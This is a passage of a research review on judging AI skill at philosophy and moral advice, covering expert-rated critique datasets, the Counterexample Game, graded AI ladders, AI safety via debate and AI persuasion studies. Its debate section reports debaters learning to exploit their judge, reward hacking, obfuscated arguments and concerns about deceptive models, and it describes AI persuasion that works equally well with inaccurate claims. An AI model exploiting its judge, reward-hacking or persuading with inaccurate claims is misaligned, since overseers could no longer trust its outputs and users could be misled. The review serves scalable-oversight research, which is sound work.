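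Meincke and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can give ethical advice of expert quality. However, they measure quality by how useful readers find the advice and how often readers prefer it, so the study could not have identified advice that readers liked but was bad. They acknowledge that participants judged substance and delivery together. Matching the style of the two sets of advice partly addresses this problem, and if it had made them equally appealing in every way, similar ratings would be decent evidence of similar quality. But in the quality-plus-appeal model, appeal covers more than prose style, since readers can also like advice because it sounds confident or tells them to do what they already wanted to do.

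Another reason for caution is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o partly on human ratings, which could by itself produce a modest lead of this kind. In a PsyPost interview about a different study, the researcher Maier warned that answers that seem compelling are not necessarily sounder. His team found that models favored inaction more strongly than people do and had a bias between "yes" and "no" that human answers lacked. A reader who sees one well-written reply at a time is unlikely to notice either bias.

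Readers' preference for machine-written advice over Appiah's also doesn't show that the advice is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from the verdicts of a single ethicist. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole frameworks. Appiah's column likewise gives one expert's good advice, and another expert might have advised the opposite.

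### Changing someone's mind

A changed mind might seem to be better evidence of philosophical competence than a high rating. Readers can rate a text highly with little effort, but they usually need a reason to give up an opinion, and a good argument can be that reason. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people changed their minds because the arguments were good.

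The studies used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In the first study, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written for one option or the other. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and the rest that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read the altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to this gap, though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

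*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, a 2023 study, found that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save others, and that people's judgments followed the advice they received. Because the same model wrote both sets of advice, its influence on people can't be evidence that it had worked out which side was right.

In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave some of them useful advice and the others nonsense, such as suggesting that someone with lazy teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Everyone then saw prepared advice on a dilemma they had already answered. People who had received nonsense trusted the chatbot much less, but the researchers' estimates imply that the selfish advice moved both groups by the same amount, nearly 18 points.

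The third study, with 663 people, compared selfish advice backed by good reasons, by no reasons, and by absurd ones. The advice without reasons made a recommendation and then restated the dilemma. The absurd advice warned that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice with good reasons moved people no more than advice without reasons, which made answers about 7 points more selfish. The absurd advice made answers about 7 points more altruistic. The team had not predicted that it would backfire and advises caution about this result.

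When the advice gave good reasons, participants agreed more that it did and rated AdviceAI higher for quality and trustworthiness, but their answers didn't change detectably more. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. In these studies, then, a changed mind was weak evidence of good reasoning and showed little more than that the advice contained nothing ridiculous. People's check gives some protection against crude incompetence, but little against the subtle kind that Dai worries about. People may weigh reasons more carefully when more than $100 is at stake, though the studies don't test this.

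### What readers would accept on reflection

One objection is that all of this treats approval as a rough gauge of something else, when in ethics there may be nothing else to measure. On some accounts, what people accept on reflection is part of what makes a moral answer right. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he thought included imagining it as fully as possible.

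If a view like this is correct, moral questions differ from Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the passage determined the right answer regardless of what readers thought. In ethics, readers' considered acceptance would be a sample of what makes an answer right. A model whose advice people still accepted after thinking it through would then be giving right answers, even if it had reached them by imitation. This seems to be the best case for taking readers seriously, and it explains why it would be strange to score moral advice while ignoring what people think of it.

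The view is disputed in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the related point that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible. The view also doesn't extend to all of philosophy, since insects might feel pain even if everyone on reflection accepted that they don't.

Even if the view is correct, the approval in these experiments is not the reflective kind it requires. In their pilot, Meincke and colleagues excluded only answers that people gave within 20 seconds of seeing the dilemma, and they say that they measured immediate preferences. Reflection involves testing advice against other cases and hearing objections to it, which people don't have to do when they rate advice on a slider. For instance, the selfish advice about the laptop reassures the seller that the uncle will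 likely understand. A reader might accept this, then wonder whether they would accept the same excuse from a cousin who had broken a promise to them. If they wouldn't, they have to give up either the excuse or their complaint against the cousin.

The third study by Landes and colleagues suggests that brief approval is not just a noisy version of reflective approval, and that averaging over many readers would not recover the reflective kind. Reflection is supposed to respond to reasons, but the readers' changes of mind barely did, so averaging more of these responses would only measure deference more precisely.

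Waiting to see whether readers' approval lasts would help somewhat in judging machine-written philosophy, but not enough. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. That persistence is impressive, but a belief can also last because nobody re-examines it. People may not know which beliefs they need to re-examine. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which a language model's messages influenced people more than they realized.

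In a fairer test, readers would see the advice alongside the strongest objection that somebody else could write. They would return a week later, and only the advice they still accepted and could defend in their own words would count. None of these experiments did this. The AI would also have to play no part in the readers' reflection, since a system that chose the objections and comparison cases could steer them to its own conclusion. Deciding which influences on reflection are legitimate would require a view about what good reasoning is, which was the thing in doubt. An easier alternative is to find readers who have already done much of this thinking, such as trained philosophers who grade arguments against a rubric.

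## Expert grading of philosophical arguments

People who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is a good one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement to measure philosophical skill without an answer key. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. Six experts rated the critiques against a written rubric, producing 1,458 ratings. An AI rates the same critiques and scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'.

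The team illustrates the idea with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of well-being is infinite. If Alice has said that she is only talking about finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant. If Bob instead objects that the theory conflicts with common intuitions that Alice has already discussed, merely restating those intuitions is weak. A reader can see these flaws without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. The team concludes that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, and easier still when the grader knows what the other side has already said.

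In support, it points out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often regard the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is good evidence that people can agree on which arguments matter, but weaker evidence that they can agree on how far an argument succeeds, which is what the raters have to decide. Grading single arguments is also only part of philosophical competence, because a model could rate every objection to utilitarianism correctly and still be bad at working out what the objections together imply about the theory.

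### The rubric and Aunt Dahlia

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Someone who found the position fully convincing should lose a share of their confidence equal to the product of these two scores. The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

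Several of the grading rules limit how much a critique's appeal can raise its scores. Reporting that most philosophers reject the position doesn't raise the strength score, and neither does sounding confident. A critique is clear if a careful reader can work out exactly what it claims, even if it is hard to read. The team included the clarity score partly because of obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for a judge to find the flaw. Style can still affect the overall score, since insight and good writing can raise a middling critique from 0.5 to about 0.6.

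One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral obligation to marry Madeline.

The first critique says this doesn't work because Premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 does contain the word "ought", but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks nobody has moral obligations could accept it. Another critique opens with almost the same sentence but says the "ought" is in Premise 2. For the conclusion to follow, that premise has to mean, among other things, that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same experts gave this critique overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

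Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique a score of 0.9. In its written reasoning, it noted that Premise 1 describes a belief but claimed that the premise still contains a hidden "ought". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes and call it fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought. They found that techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt prevented only some of these failures.

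The bad critique isn't especially well written, but it seems to appeal to judges because it looks like the standard reply to arguments of this type. A judge who recognizes the reply but doesn't check whether it fits this argument will mistake the critique for a good one.

The experts' high marks for the other critique are easier to dispute. A defender of the argument could answer that Premise 2 is only a claim that some beliefs are true, not an instruction to do anything. A rater who gives the critique full marks has to reject that answer, and so takes a side on the question the argument is about.

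The team had the same difficulty with a critique of a position that compares selecting a deaf embryo to deafening a newborn. The critique assumes that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find this view intuitive, but it faces well-known objections. Raters had to decide how much those objections should count against the critique, and they didn't always agree. In such cases, grading the argument is almost as hard as grading the conclusion.

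### How closely the experts agree

Emery Cooper, a researcher on conceptual questions, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the team mostly evaluates other raters by how far their ratings are from hers, which it calls the loss. Normally, half of the loss is the difference between the two overall scores, and the other half is a weighted average of the differences on the finer criteria. Identical ratings have a loss of 0. Opus 4's rating of the first Aunt Dahlia critique has a loss of 0.73 against Cooper's.

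| Second rater | Shared critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three people were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. This shows that the experts share a standard that GPT-5 only partly matched, but not that the standard is right. A model that was better at philosophy than all of them would also have a loss, because it would differ from Cooper wherever she was mistaken. The measure is therefore most informative about models that are clearly worse than the raters, and becomes harder to interpret as models approach the raters' level.

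The team also ran a test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques, and two more rated some. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average distance from the final consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. GPT-5's average distance was 0.169, though the comparison slightly favors the human raters because their own ratings helped form the consensus.

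Most of the large disagreements arose because the raters read the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail. Three were still large at the end, including one in which the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free. According to the critique, if one person was born without legs and another's government removed theirs at birth, it is odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper scored this critique 0.35 and the others scored it between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. The last concerned a proposal to relocate households so that every district has the same ethnic mix. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. The critique's scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether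 the proposal already accounted for this.

In one case, the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. The team's thesis predicts such agreement, but this is a single case, and long discussions can also lead colleagues to agree for bad reasons. Four of the six raters co-authored the dataset, and the team accepts that other raters might have produced different results.

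Experts can agree much less than this. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Cooper's raters had a different task, so their higher agreement may not be due to the rubric. But the law graduates' result suggests that expertise alone doesn't guarantee a shared standard.

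### Models as graders

Cooper and colleagues compared models mainly by how well they ranked critiques of the same position. A model's loss increases when it puts two critiques in the wrong order, and increases more if Cooper had rated them far apart. Random ratings have an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with a loss of 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Opus 4 and 0.158 for GPT-3.5. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better.

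The team had worried that training models to please users might damage their judgment, or that safety training might make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers need to do. Neither effect was large enough to change the ranking, but either could still have made every model slightly worse.

Many of the models can run in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out long reasoning before answering. This mode didn't consistently improve their results. With thinking, Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but the loss of Sonnet 4, a smaller Anthropic model, rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the differences were well within the margin of error. The team's best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't transfer to conceptual questions.

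That may be right, but the prompt could also explain the result. The team told every model to think step by step, so the models without the special mode also wrote out some reasoning. The comparison was between two ways of reasoning, so it may be weak evidence about the value of reasoning in general. The team believes that longer reasoning can help.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the best of them. The team had already said that top models were getting close to expert performance. It has also enlarged the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Anthropic reports that LMCA has 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, nearly all of which Cooper rated, and that it is one of three benchmarks in a Conceptual Reasoning Index. Cooper explains that AI systems might help people understand and plan for the risks of AI, but that much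 of this work lacks practical feedback and depends on the kind of argument found in philosophy.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. Adding 0.2 to every one of the model's ratings would leave the score unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that the model can tell when a critique is good enough to accept.

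*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge model with 31 billion parameters and three experts who had rated the same arguments. The model's agreement with each expert was within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. This suggests that a model of moderate size can apply roughly the same standard as experts to ordinary arguments.

### How appeal can affect the ratings

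The AI under test can't influence the ratings, because the raters judged the critiques without seeing its answers. In this respect the dataset resembles the answer key that Wen and colleagues used for their reading task. But the dataset's ratings are people's judgments of how good the critiques are, so a score based on them is still judge-mediated, and a critique's appeal can affect it.

The raters didn't see where a critique came from, but Cooper and colleagues admit that the raters could often tell when a language model had written it. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote in its own distinctive style were almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by learning to recognize the team's prose. The team suspects that it isn't very hard to score well in such meaningless ways.

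Relying on Cooper as the main rater makes the key more consistent but also builds her blind spots into it. An AI trained on these ratings would learn to predict Cooper's ratings, including whatever she tends to overrate. The second raters provide some protection, but only on the critiques they also rated.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges. This reduced her average distance from the final consensus on the 52 test critiques from 0.123 to 0.077, though she felt that the AI judgments had added little to the benefit of looking again. The more serious problem is that she chose which ratings to recheck by how much they differed from the AI judges' ratings. If she and the AI judges had both overrated an attractive but faulty critique, she would have had no reason to recheck it.

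The team's method of adding new material has the opposite effect. The team generated many critiques with language models, had its best AI judges rate them, and added some that the judges disagreed about and some that they rated highly, in some cases wrongly. This deliberately collects critiques that appeal to AI judges without being good, and is probably the dataset's best feature for testing resistance to appeal. Again, it can only expose critiques that Cooper recognized as bad.

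### The Counterexample Game

A model that can grade critiques may not be able to use them to improve a philosophical theory. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied this ability in *The Counterexample Game*, using a game that philosophy students play. One player proposes a definition, another looks for a case it gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition.

A philosopher wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then produced a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. In some chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for 10 rounds. In others, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds without knowing which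 round each came from. Opus 4.5 judged the same 60.

Some of the counterexamples were good. One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun, and everyone accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who is playing a game but not enjoying it. A later counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists call this a game. Four of the five people rejected it. Cooper's rubric would give no credit for an appeal to authority like Opus's.

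The five people judged 32% of the counterexamples valid on average, while Opus judged 60% valid. Pairs of people gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus scored 0.42 against the majority verdict. This looks at least as good as human agreement, but a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to agree with.

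If the human raters were right, Opus erred mostly by accepting bad counterexamples. Each of the 60 counterexamples received five human verdicts, giving 300 comparisons with Opus. When Opus had accepted the counterexample, the human rater rejected it in 96 of 180 comparisons, slightly more than half. When Opus had rejected it, the human rater accepted it in only 12 of 120. Opus's rejections were therefore much more informative than its approvals. This fits Dai's suggestion that plausibility is better used to discard outputs than as a training target.

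In the chains of 50 rounds, Opus rated the definitions as slightly more accurate after the first two rounds of repair and no better after that. Their average length grew from 11 words to 95, largely because the models kept adding exceptions. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Letting the models see earlier rounds made no clear difference. When Opus played alone, it repeatedly added and removed some conditions. For example, its definition of "expert" gained or lost a requirement to understand underlying principles about four times per chain.

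The accuracy ratings had stopped rising long before, so the falling share of valid counterexamples may not mean that the definitions had become hard to fault. Drucker and Mahowald partly allow for that explanation, noting that models struggle to find valid counterexamples as definitions become more refined. They also suggest that the definitions may have failed to improve because the models were repairing flaws that weren't there. They didn't have people play the same game, so the results don't show that a human pair would have done better over a similar number of rounds.

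### Automatic checks modeled on an expert

Some checks on philosophical reasoning seem more mechanical than grading. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) introduces a system that answers an open question with a tree of choices. Someone who asks whether we should fear death first chooses how to approach the question, for example by asking whether death deprives us of anything. Each choice leads to further choices and eventually to an answer. The philosophy trees average 60 decisions and 140 answers.

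The system tests each tree with six checks, and another program rewrites the parts that fail:

- Each step has one clear effect.
- The wording of an option matches the step it leads to.
- The options differ from each other.
- No option contradicts an earlier choice.
- No reasonable option is missing.
- Each question follows naturally from the one before.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, performs all six pass-or-fail checks. The team was inspired by proof assistants, and the list resembles a formal proof check, but the results depend on what the model rates as plausible. To check that a step is clear, for instance, the model tries to generate a different result that it would also rate as plausible. The same model also generates and repairs the trees, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

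The model's judgments of plausibility also depend on an expert. The team worked with one philosophy professor, one AI alignment researcher and one poet, and revised the instructions until the checks fitted each expert's sense of good reasoning. Afterward, the checks matched the experts' verdicts on new written test cases 91% of the time. But if the philosophy professor had overlooked a way of approaching the fear of death, checks that always matched the professor's verdicts would miss it too.

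Ye and colleagues settled which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate by consulting one professor. This matters more in philosophy than it might elsewhere because, as the professor told them, philosophers mostly argue about those things rather than about which path to take through such a tree. The team says that the checks reflect one vision of good reasoning and don't certify the result. The checks are useful for finding vague steps and missing options in bulk, but they still count as judge-mediated under the three questions from the start of the report.

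### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog would go further and eventually replace the experts with AI graders. Philosophers would grade only the first generation of AI systems, and each generation would then grade the next. The graders would assess how well a system reasons and try not to reward agreement with their own views. He also suggests building several lines of AI graders and trusting the conclusions they converge on.

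The plan needs graders to recognize philosophy that is better than their own. The Counterexample Game gives this premise some support. Opus 4.5 judged counterexamples it had written itself, and people accepted 47% of the ones it accepted, compared with 32% of all of them. Opus was therefore a better critic than author, and keeping only the counterexamples it accepted would have improved the set. However, more than half of those would still have been bad by the human raters' standard. Training the next model to win Opus's approval would therefore reward the mistakes Opus missed along with the good counterexamples.

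Recognizing the better argument also gets harder as the candidates get closer in quality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that swapping the order of two arguments changed the larger judge model's choice for 2.6% of pairs when people strongly preferred one argument, and for 16.6% when people were almost evenly divided. Training a model that is already excellent at philosophy would depend on distinguishing excellent work from slightly better work.

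Small errors can add up over several generations. Suppose each generation's grades correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, which would be very good agreement, and the errors are random and independent. The correlation with the original philosophers' grades would then be 0.59 after five generations and 0.35 after ten. When Opus 4.5 and the human raters scored how important each counterexample was, Opus's scores correlated at only 0.59 with the human consensus, although noise in the human scores accounts for some of the disagreement.

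This calculation doesn't rule out the ladder, because later graders are supposed to depart from the philosophers. If they are better graders, some of the lost correlation is progress. But a philosopher who disagrees with a tenth-generation grade can't tell whether the AI's judgment has improved on theirs or whether nine rounds of small mistakes have made it worse.

Errors that all go in the same direction are worse than random ones. Opus 4.5 was far more likely to accept a counterexample that people rejected than to reject one that people accepted, and a successor trained to get high grades from it would probably inherit some of that leniency. Comparing several lines of AI graders would reveal random errors, which would differ between lines, but not a bias that all the lines had picked up from the same philosophers or training text. On Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and his host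 discussed how people could lock in something mediocre through a bias of this type, by selecting against moral reasoning that strikes them as weird. Many views that most people now accept, such as the wrongness of slavery, once struck many people as weird.

There is a little evidence about what happens when a model trains on its own grades. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes a small model that practiced moral argument and was rewarded according to its own verdicts. Afterward it was more decisive but also, in the subtitle's word, "pliable". When choosing the better of two arguments, it agreed with people about as often as before, roughly 82% of the time on pairs where it gave a stable answer both before and after training. The ladder works only if judgment improves, but this was one small model grading itself, and a line of larger models that began with philosophers' grades might do better.

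Bentham's Bulldog offers the plan only as a possibility. He accepts that the ability to recognize good philosophy might at some point stop exceeding the ability to produce it, though he would be surprised if the pattern ended abruptly. He also considers that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case higher grades need not lead to the truth. He doubts this because people already seem to know some philosophical truths, and skill with arguments can't by itself explain that knowledge. But the knowledge may come from good starting intuitions, which graders could miss if they assess only the quality of the reasoning.

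A developer who tried the ladder could at least check each generation of graders against cases with known flaws. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are a good model because they begin alike and differ mainly in which premise they criticize, and a grader that can't tell them apart shouldn't be used for training. Philosophers could write hundreds of such pairs, keep them out of the training data, and stop the process if a new generation did worse than the last. This would catch a decline in skills that philosophers already have, but not errors too subtle for them to plant. To find those errors, a human judge would need help from something at least as capable as the AI that made them, such as a second AI with an incentive to expose the first.

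## Debate verdicts

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI to expose the first one's errors, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that a judge who couldn't evaluate an answer alone could do so after hearing the best objections to it. The verdict is still judge-mediated because it depends on which side the judge finds more convincing, though each debater is meant to stop the other from winning just by sounding convincing.

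### How the game works

1. Two AI agents, which can be copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The agents play many such games and get better at winning, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so the game doesn't force them to lie. In most later experiments, by contrast, the researchers assign one debater the wrong answer.

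In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination in every respect, because the debate follows a single line of argument and each agent has a reason to attack the other's weakest point.

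In theory, debate lets a limited judge settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has miscounted. They keep halving, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge can test for primality. Without debate, a judge with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and is believed to be much larger than NP.

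The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, two agents playing optimally will both tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a lie would give the opponent an easy win. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

A small experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its story. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

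### Hidden passages

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate between language models on QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, and a tool checked whether its quotations came from the text. For comparison, other judges took part in a setup called consultancy, where they questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

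| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With one advisor | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team then made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made the judge less accurate when a lone advisor argued for an answer, which fits what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models for approval. In debates, it made the judge more accurate, and the side with the right answer improved more than its opponent.

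This is encouraging because it means that selecting for a judge's approval can favor the truth if there is an opponent. But the result probably depended largely on the quotations. Khan and colleagues admit that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They also note that their models had already been trained with RLHF and tended toward honesty, so the result might not extend to deceptive models.

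*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes differences between earlier experiments on the same dataset, which had conflicting results on whether debate helps. In a study that found no benefit, the judges could read the story for a short time, while in one that found a benefit, they couldn't read it at all but could question the debaters until they were satisfied. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding evidence the judge lacks, rather than from helping the judge reason. In philosophy, the judge can usually read the same arguments as the debaters, so there is seldom a hidden passage for them to reveal.

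### Debates with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to that situation by using programming problems and abstract visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of the model acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. In the other two, the critic made no detectable difference.

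In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement without checking the reasons for it. The team says five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a judge that doesn't check objections can't benefit much from correct ones.

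Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference either, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which a long exchange narrows the dispute to something the judge can check. Perhaps the disputes over these problems didn't need much narrowing, or the models weren't good at narrowing them. The team didn't test whether rebuttals matter in training.

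Experiments with human judges have been more favorable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard a single advisor. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and didn't improve with a single advisor. Debate did correct judgments, but final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The team also says that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that difference was far from statistically significant.

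Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. When similar models deliberated together, initially correct minorities gave up their answers more often than initially incorrect ones corrected theirs. The opposite was true in more diverse groups.

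Most of these experiments used already trained models and didn't train them further on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues summarize two 2026 studies that did train models through debate. In one, training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The other gave the first evidence that debate training produces less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

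### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob can win only if he knows which half Alice has miscounted. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which arises when the honest debater lacks this kind of knowledge. The dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a mistake. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either.

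Suppose an argument has 100 equally plausible-looking steps, one of which is wrong. An opponent that has to name the bad step has a 1% chance of choosing correctly. Otherwise it attacks a sound step and loses. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some long arguments are correct and look just the same.

Honesty can also require more computation than lying. The original scheme assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Obfuscated arguments remained a problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed in 2025 with prover-estimator debate.

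In that protocol, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how probable each one is. The estimator can doubt the whole argument without finding the mistake. If each of 100 necessary steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the estimator can assign 99% to every step but only about 37% to the whole argument. To win, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

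However, an honest prover with a correct 100-step argument can lose in the same way. The guarantee therefore requires the truth to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift a little. An argument with several independent lines of support might qualify, but a long chain in which every step is necessary usually won't. This theoretical result doesn't show which real questions have stable arguments.

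### Persuasion without an opponent

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades when nobody argues back. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

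The experts included 56 elite debaters. Four were world champions, and the others had reached at least the semifinals of a major international contest. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
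| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

About eight more hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve the debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

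In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An automated system checked the factual claims in the conversations. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (0.05). The study didn't measure whether people ended up with the right opinion, since policy proposals have no established correct answers.

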